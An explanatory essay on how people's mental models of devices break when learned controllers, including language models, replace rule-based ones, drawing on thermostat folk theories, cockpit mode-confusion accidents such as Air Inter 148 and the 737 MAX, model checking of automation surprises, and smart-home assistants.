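# Broken user mental models when learned models replace deterministic device controllers

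## How people understand devices, and what a learned controller changes

A mental model is a person's idea of how a device behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. People have mental models of light switches, car pedals, ovens and voice assistants, and they build them mostly through use. For decades, these devices followed fixed rules. An engineer decided what each button did, and that did not change. Manufacturers now leave some of those decisions to models fitted to data and, since 2025, to language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The device may look much the same, but people can no longer use habits they formed on the older version to predict what it will do.

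Those habits were never based on an accurate understanding of the device. For his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They forgot details, mixed up the features of similar machines and distrusted functions they knew about. They also pressed the clear button several times before each problem on every calculator, although only the simplest type needed clearing. Norman thought this was sensible, because a rule that works on every machine saves the effort of remembering which machines need clearing, and an extra press does no harm.

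A mental model can be wrong and still be useful if it predicts well enough. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, describes the key feature of a mental model as the ability to "run" it, which means trying out an action in one's head and seeing what would follow. The report distinguishes this from rote knowledge of a sequence of steps. Someone who knows only the exact phrase that turns on the kitchen light has no model to run when the phrase stops working.

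### Two theories of the thermostat

People can operate a home thermostat with a wrong model of how it works. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, drew on general interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households and on eight longer interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and the thermostat. He inferred two "folk theories" from the way people talked, using the term for shared explanations that people pick up from everyday life rather than from specialists.

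Under the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a single speed, so turning the dial up further makes it run longer but no harder. Under the valve theory, the dial controls how fast heat comes out, as a tap controls water. An informant whom Kempton calls Bill compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. In a cold house, Bill might turn the dial up high to get warm fast and then turn it down again, though he felt this was a little sinful.

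Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory as wrong. However, the valve theory correctly describes other devices. Kempton points out that homes contain far more valves than self-regulating devices, and Bill's list of similar machines included taps and electric mixers. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) traces the valve theory to old steam radiators, which did heat a room faster when someone opened the valve further.

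Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he had little evidence for this figure. Two of his 12 informants gave the theory in full and at least three more gave parts of it. In a study of 38 rural houses in Wales, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up quicker with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first. This last result suggests that many people know both theories and use whichever one comes to mind. Kempton also had the impression, without formal data, that most people held a mixture of the two.

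He also looked at hourly recordings of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed when people got up, ate, went out or went to bed. In another it changed at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake, and over two years it ranged from 61 to 85 °F. Kempton interpreted the second pattern as a result of the valve theory. But he had not interviewed these families, and he conceded that a couple who disagreed about the temperature could produce the same pattern.

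The paper explains that the valve theory survives because it often works in practice. A person who holds it will turn up the heat when the weather gets colder. A perfect thermostat would make that unnecessary, but real houses have draughts and cold back rooms, so the adjustment helps. The same person will turn the dial high on coming in from the cold. The furnace works no faster, but the walls and furniture are still cold when the air first reaches the right temperature, so a spell of hotter air makes the person comfortable sooner. A valve theorist also correctly expects a lower setting to use less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One informant's husband, who held the correct feedback theory, wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to make it all up in the morning. His mistake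 costs more in heating than needless adjustments to the dial.

The valve theory has its own drawbacks, mainly wasted effort and the occasional dial left on high. It is also hard to dislodge, because contrary evidence does little if the theory keeps the house warm. Bill remembered that his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, which a valve cannot do, and during the interview he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain it. Seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten the feedback theory and had probably gone back to his old ways.

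Researchers have since added to the list. In *When mental models grow (c)old*, Bremer describes a timer theory, in which a higher setting makes the boiler run longer, and a switch theory, in which the thermostat is just an on/off switch.

### What happened when the valves changed

Kempton could not connect his interviews to his recordings. A later field trial had a related gap, but it observed people whose heating controls had just been replaced, which Kempton could not do. *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) analysed dial movements from 47 flats in a care home in Portsmouth. In early 2019 a research project had replaced the flats' manual radiator valves, which residents could only open or close fully, with thermostatic ones. Residents set the new valves to a temperature between 10 and 30 °C, and each valve shuts off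 the hot water once the room reaches that temperature. The records cover about 12 months between March 2019 and April 2020, with nothing from July to October because the communication system had failed.

Aragon and colleagues sorted the flats by how often residents changed the setting. Low interactors (24.5%) touched the dial too rarely for anyone to guess at their mental model. Medium interactors (49%) made a median of 13 changes in the living room, most often in cold weather, which fits the feedback theory. High interactors (26.5%) made a median of 167, many of them from one end of the scale to the other, in a daily pattern that had little to do with the outdoor temperature.

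The paper's main finding is that only half of the residents used the valves in line with how the valves work. Aragon and colleagues set the boundaries between groups at the lower and upper quantiles of the interaction count, so about half of the residents would have fallen in the middle group whatever they believed. The figure is therefore weak evidence, and we cannot estimate from the trial how common each theory is.

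The high interactors' behavior is better evidence. They mostly skipped the settings in between, which a person who thinks of the dial as a tap has reason to use, so they were probably not Kempton's valve theorists, despite their many adjustments. Aragon and colleagues conclude that they were operating the new valve as if it were the old one, fully open or fully closed, even though staff and researchers had explained the new valves to them. Other explanations are possible. The screen lit up only while someone turned the dial, and nothing marked which way was up. Residents complained about both, so some may have turned the dial all the way because they could not read it. Some may also have had dementia, and nobody systematically interviewed the residents about what they believed. Still, the carry-over explanation fits the pattern well, and everything that follows builds on this basic case,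 in which people keep their old habits after the controller changes.

### Deterministic and learned controllers

Neither valve in Portsmouth had learned anything from data. Both were deterministic controllers, meaning that each always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Furia, Mandrioli and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Time in Computing*, give the standard definition: a system is deterministic if its current state and its input together fix its next state. In symbols,

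$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ is the input and $f$ is a function, so that it returns exactly one answer. Their example is a light button. If the light is off and someone presses the button, the light goes on, and nothing else can happen.

A thermostat's behaviour can depend on its state as well as on the setting and the room temperature. Most home thermostats allow a small band around the setting to keep the furnace from constantly switching on and off. Suppose the setting is 20 °C and the band is half a degree either way. The furnace starts below 19.5 °C, stops above 20.5 °C, and in between keeps doing whatever it was doing. At 20.2 °C, it is therefore running if the house has been warming up and off if the house has been cooling down. A person who checks the dial and the room thermometer sees the same readings in both cases but different behaviour.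 The rule is deterministic only for an observer who also knows the state, which here is whether the furnace was already running. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, makes the general point that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on what one counts as the input and the behaviour.

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of from rules written by hand. Its output can depend on more than a person would think to count:

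$$y = h_v(x, c, r)$$

Here $x$ is the request and the current state of the devices, $c$ is context such as earlier conversation, $r$ is a random draw, and $v$ is the version of the model in use. Not every learned controller has all of these. For example, a thermostat that fits a heating schedule to last month's settings may involve no random draw.

Language models can have all of these properties. A language model is a neural network fitted to a very large body of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software may always pick the most likely candidate, or it may pick at random, weighted by the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. To operate a lamp, the model writes a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out.

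*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests language models as home assistants. The model works from the request, the state of the home, the dialogue so far and long-term memory. It is told to act directly if these point to one device and one action, and otherwise to ask. "Turn it down" could then mean the heating or the music, depending on what the household was talking about a minute ago.

People have good reasons to want a learned controller. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) reports that assistants such as Alexa and Google Assistant usually struggle with implicit and complex commands. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes a user-study participant who could not work out how to make the house feel like a cinema using a conventional smart-home app. The same paper's user studies found that existing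 agents that relied heavily on a language model handled natural requests but gave unstable outcomes.

A controller can be both learned and deterministic, although people often use the words as opposites. "Deterministic" describes how outputs relate to inputs, while "learned" describes where the rule came from. A learned controller with sampling switched off and its version frozen can be as deterministic as a light button, and a hand-written one can be nondeterministic. Furia and colleagues, for example, mention an arbiter that chooses arbitrarily between two simultaneous requests for the same resource.

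### Randomness, hidden boundaries and change

Complaints that a learned device is "unpredictable" tend to run together three properties, and the formula helps to pull them apart.

Randomness is variation that comes from $r$ alone. The same request, in the same context and to the same version, may get a different answer when repeated. No mental model can predict an individual draw of $r$, though a person might learn how likely each answer is.

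*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term error boundary for the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This boundary can be fixed and still be too intricate for anyone to learn. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study of game-playing AIs in which the researchers had deliberately planted faults. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. The rule involves no chance, and a player who understood it could lure the enemy elsewhere, but to a player who didn't, the AI would have seemed to stop attacking at random.

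Bansal and colleagues explain that this illusion can arise when the system uses features the user cannot see. Two cases that differ only in those features look identical to the user, who sees the system succeed on one and fail on the other for no apparent reason. The thermostat at 20.2 °C is a small-scale example.

A device's behavior can change over time through $v$, when the manufacturer replaces the model, or through $c$, as the device accumulates a record of the household. On any given day the device may be entirely consistent and its limits easy to learn, but the limits a person learned last month may no longer apply.

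It is useful to distinguish these properties because they call for different remedies. Switching off sampling removes $r$ but leaves the error boundary as intricate as it was, and a simple boundary is little help if the next version moves it. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that mental models inherited from deterministic technologies systematically mischaracterise systems such as language models. The claim is plausible, though it rests on a synthesis of theory and not on an experiment. However, the trait they put first is "jagged intelligence", meaning superhuman performance on some tasks next to brittle failure on others. This trait concerns the error boundary, so it would remain in a model that gave the same answer every time.

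*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) notes that determinism does not imply predictability. A household device can be deterministic and still unpredictable to its users, even if it isn't chaotic. For example, a fitted model that combines hundreds of inputs by a fixed formula is deterministic, but nobody can calculate its output in their head.

Much simpler rules can also surprise people. Bremer recounts a study by Skrebe and Stumpf in which 14 people responded to scenarios about an automated heating system. In one, the system turned the heating off because demand on the energy network was high, and seven participants wanted to override it. In another, it started warming a room early so that the room would be comfortable on time, and nine tried to lower the target temperature. An engineer could write either behaviour as a single fixed rule, but the participants reacted as they would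 have to an ordinary thermostat, which does neither. Decades earlier, pilots had the same difficulty with cockpit systems that followed fixed rules. Researchers who studied them described automation surprise, when a system does something its user did not expect, and mode confusion, when the user acts as if the system were in a different setting from the one it is in.

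## Surprises from deterministic automation in aircraft and cars

Airline pilots spend much of a flight instructing automation instead of moving the controls themselves. They enter a route, altitude or speed into a flight management system, a computer that then steers the aircraft and sets the engine power. The system follows fixed rules and pilots train on it, yet in a 1980s survey, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% said it had modes and features they did not understand.

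A mode is a setting that changes what an input does. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone presses "VCR" to start a film, and then the phone rings. They press "mute" and nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still set to the video recorder. The remote doesn't show its mode, so the user has to remember which device button they pressed last.

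In an aircraft, the mode can also change without anyone pressing a button. A Boeing 737-300 pilot can set the autopilot to hold a chosen rate of climb. If the climb is too steep to keep the airspeed within limits, the system switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb may then change dramatically.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next. They also found that crews mostly discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

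### What pilots knew about their flight management systems

Much of the evidence comes from studies that Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran at Ohio State University in the early 1990s. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, many described incidents in which the flight management system had surprised them. The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates a descent path and flies it. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture this path and so could not always predict what the system would do to stay on it.

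In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the aircraft should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the crew started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

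Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 54 more described entries that the computer had rejected. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and some entries needed a different format in each. The error message did not help pilots find the right format, and some of the failed entries contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitudes.

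Pilots who had been surprised by the automation may have been more likely to reply, so these counts are a poor guide to how often surprises happen. For their next study, Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included situations known to cause trouble. Fourteen of the pilots already flew the 737-300 and had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller while an observer recorded what each pilot did. At quiet moments, the pilots also answered questions about what the automation would do next.

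Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing a route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. They had more trouble with unusual situations. Just before takeoff, they had to explain how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, pushes them forward again after the pilot has pulled them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. When the instructor asked directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three realised their mistake and two were unsure. Of the four who included the step, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

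The pilots also had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams leading to the runway. They might need to do this quickly if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Three methods worked. Three pilots knew all of them, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven named at least one method that worked and at least one that did not.

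During the final descent, the researchers made one of these beams fail. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, where the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared. Eight pilots, five of them experienced on the 737-300, switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards.

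Some of these results rest on what pilots said they would do. A few argued later that they would have held the thrust levers back by hand during the abandoned takeoff, but a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has little reason to hold them. The scenario also packed many rare events into an hour, so its error rates can't be taken as those of everyday flying. The study is still good evidence that a pilot can fly with a system for a thousand hours and have gaps in their mental model that no ordinary flight has exposed.

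Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested pilots in a full simulation of the Airbus A320, which had more advanced automation, and again found mode errors and surprises. Crews seemed to have more opportunities than before to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems did more on their own.

### Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft came down at 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft was descending at nearly four times the planned rate.

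A320 pilots used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute, depending on the mode, and both values appeared in the same small window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the crash by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the window would have shown "-3.3" for the descent the crew wanted and "-33" for the one they got. The name of the active mode appeared near the number.

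The French investigation commission could not prove that the crew had confused the two modes, but it considered an error of this kind quite probable and a fault in the control panel very improbable. According to an extract on the Aviation Safety Network website, the commission also thought the design of the mode controls could have contributed to the accident.

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examines why the crew did not notice the abnormal descent in the about 45 seconds they had. The pilots had never met before that day and hardly spoke beyond what the job required. On six occasions the co-pilot should have announced a mode change but did not. Both men were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway and had left the descent to the autopilot, believing it was flying normally. The commission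 noted that in past accidents such a mental image had been "spectacularly resistant" to signs that it was wrong.

Investigators also considered whether moving throttles would have alerted the crew to the mistake. On many aircraft the throttles move when the automation changes the power, and the pilot can feel this by hand, but the A320's throttles stay still. If they had moved, they would have stopped about a fifth of their range away from their position in a normal descent. The commission doubted that this would have helped much, because the throttles would still have moved in the direction the crew expected and stopped close to the normal position.

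Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. A simulation showed that the alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Pilots take about six seconds to react on average, and the autopilot would have needed seven more to stop the descent. The commission still declined to conclude that the alarm would have saved this flight, because crews used to false alarms sometimes ignore a real one. In two similar incidents, however, this alarm alerted the crew to the wrong descent mode. After the accident, the display was changed to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

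### Asiana 214

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The pilot at the controls wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change, which flies the plane to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above the plane, so the plane started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that pulling the levers back also switched the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed. In slides titled *Operational Factors*, the NTSB adds that the pilot had not called out the earlier switch to flight level change, so the others had no spoken cue that the automation was doing something new.

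The pilot then lowered the nose. The engines were idling and the automation was no longer maintaining airspeed. By the time the crew decided to abandon the landing, the aircraft could not climb away, and it struck a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that 49 passengers and crew were seriously injured.

The NTSB concluded that the crew probably caused the Asiana 214 crash by mismanaging the descent, accidentally switching off automatic speed control, failing to monitor the airspeed and reacting too late. The board also named the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, the aviation news service AIN reports in *Asiana 214*. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training both described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

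Asiana admitted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed. But according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana's argument has some merit, because pilots use an autothrottle mainly to control speed. But a crew who checked the airspeed would have seen the danger without knowing anything about HOLD.

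### The Boeing 737 MAX

The controls of the 737 MAX looked and felt like those of earlier 737s, but Boeing had added a function behind them. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to make the MAX handle like the previous model. The 737 already had a defence against failures in the other automated systems that could move the stabiliser. If a pilot pulled the control column against an unwanted movement, a switch under the cockpit floor stopped the stabiliser's motor. MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so its designers made it disable this switch whenever it was active.

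*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes the problem facing a pilot whose aircraft was pitching down. Pulling back would stop the stabiliser if the autopilot was moving it, but not if MCAS was. The pilot had no sure way of telling which system was responsible, so could not predict what pulling back would do. The paper calls this "apparent non-determinism" and treats it as a kind of mode error. The thermostat at 20.2 °C posed the same problem on a small scale.

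Barshi and colleagues used the Indonesian investigators' report to reconstruct the Lion Air flight, whose crew did not know that MCAS existed. A sensor on the left side of the aircraft was giving false readings. From takeoff, these caused a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, this armed MCAS, which began to push the nose down in response to the same false readings.

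The captain kept correcting this with a thumb switch through 21 activations but never said so aloud, and he may not have been fully aware of doing it. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly been briefed on MCAS and how to disable it. If so, ignorance of the new function cannot explain both crashes.

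### Running the machine and the mental model side by side

Engineers can look for such traps before anyone uses the machine. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed describing both the machine and the user's mental model as finite state machines, which list the states a system can be in and give a rule for which state follows each event. A computer then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and looks for a point where they don't match.

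Even a system as simple as cruise control can surprise a driver. Andre and Degani recount an incident in which Degani, driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

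Andre and Degani divide the system into five levels, which the following table simplifies.

| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | What leads to another level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | Switching on leads to 2 |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | Pressing "set speed" leads to 5 |
| 3 | On, speed stored, not engaged | Driver | Pressing "resume" leads to 5 |
| 4 | Engaged, but overridden | Driver, with the gas pedal | Slowing to the set speed leads to 5, and braking to 3 |
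| 5 | Engaged and active | Cruise control | Pressing the gas pedal leads to 4, and braking to 3 |

Switching the system off returns it to level 1 from any level. Only the change from level 4 to level 5 happens without the driver pressing or moving something at that moment.

Now take a driver whose mental model has no level 4. This driver believes that the gas pedal cancels the cruise control just as the brake does, so that it stays out of the way until someone presses "resume". The machine and the mental model should always give the same answer about who controls the speed. The search starts with both at level 1, tries every event, notes each new pair of levels and carries on from there. It stops when it finds a disagreement or runs out of new pairs. With five levels on one side and four on the other, there can be at most 20 pairs. One of the paths it finds is this:

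| Event | Machine | Driver's mental model | Same answer about who controls the speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches on | 2 | 2 | Yes, the driver |
| Driver presses "set speed" at 40 | 5 | 5 | Yes, the cruise control |
| Driver presses the gas pedal | 4 | 3 | Yes, the driver |
| Driver lifts off and the car slows to 40 | 5 | 3 | No |

The driver's mental model becomes wrong when the driver presses the gas pedal, but nothing in the car's behaviour reveals the error at first. In Degani's case, the difference became apparent only after ten miles.

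A correct mental model would not have been enough to prevent this. Degani's car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, and at levels 2 and 4 its switches looked the same. Let $o(s)$ be what the driver can observe in state $s$, and let $f$ be the rule that gives the next state, as before. The driver cannot predict the effect of an event $u$ if there are two states $s$ and $s'$ for which

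$$o(s) = o(s') \quad \text{but} \quad o(f(s,u)) \neq o(f(s',u))$$

When the driver lifts off the gas pedal, a car at level 2 just slows down, while a car at level 4 slows to 40 and then holds that speed. A driver who does not remember setting the cruise control cannot tell which will happen, even if they understand the system well. Andre and Degani think a display should show this so that drivers don't have to rely on memory.

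Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which is supposed to level the aircraft off at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself into a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, and with capture disarmed, it would no longer level off at 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed that altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

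Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the climb mode and whether capture was armed. In the pilot's simpler model, capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The two agree as long as

$$\text{capture on in the pilot's model} \iff \text{capture armed} \;\text{ or }\; \text{mode} = \text{levelling off}$$

A search program called Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds. The violation occurs when the pilot arms capture, gets close to the target altitude and then selects a new rate of climb, as the captain had done.

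Rushby also used the search to test repairs. Leveson and Palmer had found the same trap by studying a specification by hand and suggested a fix. When Rushby applied their fix, the program found a new disagreement, because telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude now disarmed capture. He corrected this, and the program found another disagreement when the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling off. After one more change, the program checked all seven remaining combinations of states and found no errors.

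He then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture was on could flip at any moment. A light showing whether capture was armed was enough to prevent surprises, as long as the pilot looked at it before every action.

A clean result shows only that this description of the machine agrees with this description of the user. Rushby did not know whether his version matched the real autopilot, and he based the mental model on what a pilot might plausibly believe. The method also does not address pilots who are overloaded or who recall the wrong model under stress. Its advantage over simulator trials is that it covers every sequence of events, including those no test pilot would think to try.

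### Why a language model does not fit the method

Rushby's method needs a complete list of the machine's states and transitions, or a simplified list that leaves out nothing important. He simplified his by abstraction, for example by recording only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, because the exact altitude did not matter. Such abstraction is possible when somebody wrote the controller's rules and an analyst can see what they depend on.

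Nobody has such a list for a language model. Its input is text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-item sequences, even without counting the earlier conversation. Rushby describes searches through tens of millions of states as routine. A language model that accepts a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to search.

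Abstraction does not help much either, because no one can tell from the model's very large set of fitted numbers which differences in wording have no effect on its behaviour. An analyst might want to treat "turn it down" and "turn it down a bit" as the same request, but could not be sure that the model would respond to both in the same way.

Random sampling adds a separate problem. A search program can handle a machine with several possible next states by following all of them. But if the software samples from the whole vocabulary, almost any tool call has some tiny probability of following almost any request, so the search would uselessly report that every request can lead to every action. Engineers need to know how likely each action is, and they have to estimate that from repeated trials.

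The method still works on the device itself. An oven has few states and accepts few commands, so an analyst can assume the language model might send any commands in any order and check whether any sequence leads to a dangerous state. If one does, a fixed rule can block it.

### Faulty mental models or faulty teamwork

Rushby's method attributes the surprise to a mismatch between a machine and one person's mental model of it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a dispute over whether automation surprise is better explained by individual users' faulty mental models or by the way crew and machine work together.

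In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation that was working properly had done something unexpected, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. In one scenario, the aircraft overshot a radio beam after a sharp turn. This is easy to understand because a pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty, and 83% of the pilots who got this question gave only sound explanations. In another, the aircraft missed its altitude limits on a computer-managed descent, and just 21% gave only sound explanations.

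Pilots' performance varied widely on four of the five scenarios, and neither flying experience nor the source of their training explained the variation. Mauro and colleagues conclude that current training does not reliably give pilots a deep understanding of the automation. They want pilots to learn what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target.

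According to Woods and Sarter, people who blame "human error" and people who blame "over-automation" both make the mistake of treating pilot and machine as separate parts and asking which one broke. After incidents, developers told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed". Accident analyses find that human performance contributes to about 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps, and some people take this as a reason to retrain pilots or remove them. Woods and Sarter argue that accidents are rare because pilots' skill usually makes up for clumsy design.

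The cruise control and Lion Air examples both count against a purely individual explanation. Even a driver with better knowledge could not tell which of two identical-looking states the car was in, and the Lion Air captain's colleague never learned what the captain was doing with his thumb. But the system's design cannot explain why pilots who read the same scenario gave such different answers. The teamwork account is also hard to test, because almost any accident involving a crew and an autopilot would count as a breakdown in coordination. Woods and Sarter themselves list gaps in mental models among the conditions for surprise.

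In practice, the disagreement is mostly about whether to put effort into training or design. Mauro and colleagues tested whether pilots could explain a surprise on paper, which is easier than anticipating one in flight. They did not test whether better explanations lead to fewer surprises. The choice is simpler for household devices such as lamps, because almost nobody is trained to use them.

### A legal requirement for predictable behaviour

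Regulators first concentrated on displays. Under a special condition for the A320, European authorities required its automation to show the crew the active mode, and the position of a button did not count as a sufficient indication. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg did display its mode.

After a series of accidents, the FAA studied crews' problems with automation together with foreign authorities, manufacturers and airlines, and published its findings in June 1996. The study cited the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, in which the pilot had struggled against the autopilot. The aviation journalist Learmount reported that, according to the study, pilots often had a poor understanding of what the automation did. Most said they had learned to handle it on the job and that becoming competent took about a year of airline flying. Ten years later, according to the Flight Safety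 Foundation (2006), a new working group was set to review the results of the study's more than 50 recommendations. Incident reports suggested that crews were still having trouble with the automation.

The 1996 study led to a US rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013. It applies to the cockpit equipment that the crew of a large aircraft use. Manufacturers must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can use it safely, and its behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" wherever that behaviour matters for operating the aircraft. The crew must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. Software that follows fixed rules can still fail this standard if pilots can't predict what it will do.

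## How a language model turns a request into a device action

Suppose someone in a living room says "make it dimmer in here" to a voice assistant. The assistant has to turn the sound into words, work out what the person wants, choose a lamp, send it a command and report what happened. Template-based assistants, which match speech to a fixed list of commands, and assistants built on language models both go through these steps. But they fail at different steps, and the person gets different clues when they do.

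### The request in a template-based assistant

Speech recognition software turns a spoken request into text, sometimes getting a word wrong. *AI agents for the smart home*, a June 2024 post from the makers of the open-source smart-home program Home Assistant, describes an assistant that compares this text with a list of stored sentences. Each sentence is linked to an "intent", a predefined action that controls a device or looks something up. A sentence for dimming lights might have blanks for the room and the brightness. If the request matches that sentence, the assistant fills in the blanks and runs the action.

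If nothing matches, perhaps because nobody wrote a sentence with "dimmer" in it, the assistant says it did not understand and the lamp stays as it was. This is annoying but easy to learn from, because the person can see that nothing happened and will get the same answer tomorrow. After a few tries they find a phrase that works, such as "set the living room lamp to 30%", and stick to it. The assistant can also match the wrong command, such as when it mishears "bedroom" as "bathroom", but the cause is not hard to guess because the bathroom light changes.

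### The same request in a language-model assistant

A language model tries to interpret almost any text, so a misheard sentence can lead to an action where a template-based assistant would have found no match and taken no action.

The model needs a description of the home to interpret the request. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt lists the devices in each room with their current settings, such as a bedroom light at brightness 65 out of 100, and then the commands that the model may use. It also includes an instruction to write "error_input" if a device or function does not exist, and it ends with the person's request.

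When someone says "make it dimmer in here", the model can't tell which room they mean unless the software adds the microphone's location, and it has to choose the brightness itself. It may base that choice on what the household asked for in the past. *Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the appliance maker Midea that looks up stored preferences and can rewrite a request before acting on it. "Make it dimmer" might become "set the reading lamp to 20%". If the stored preference is out of date, the lamp goes to the wrong level, and the person can't work out why from what they said.

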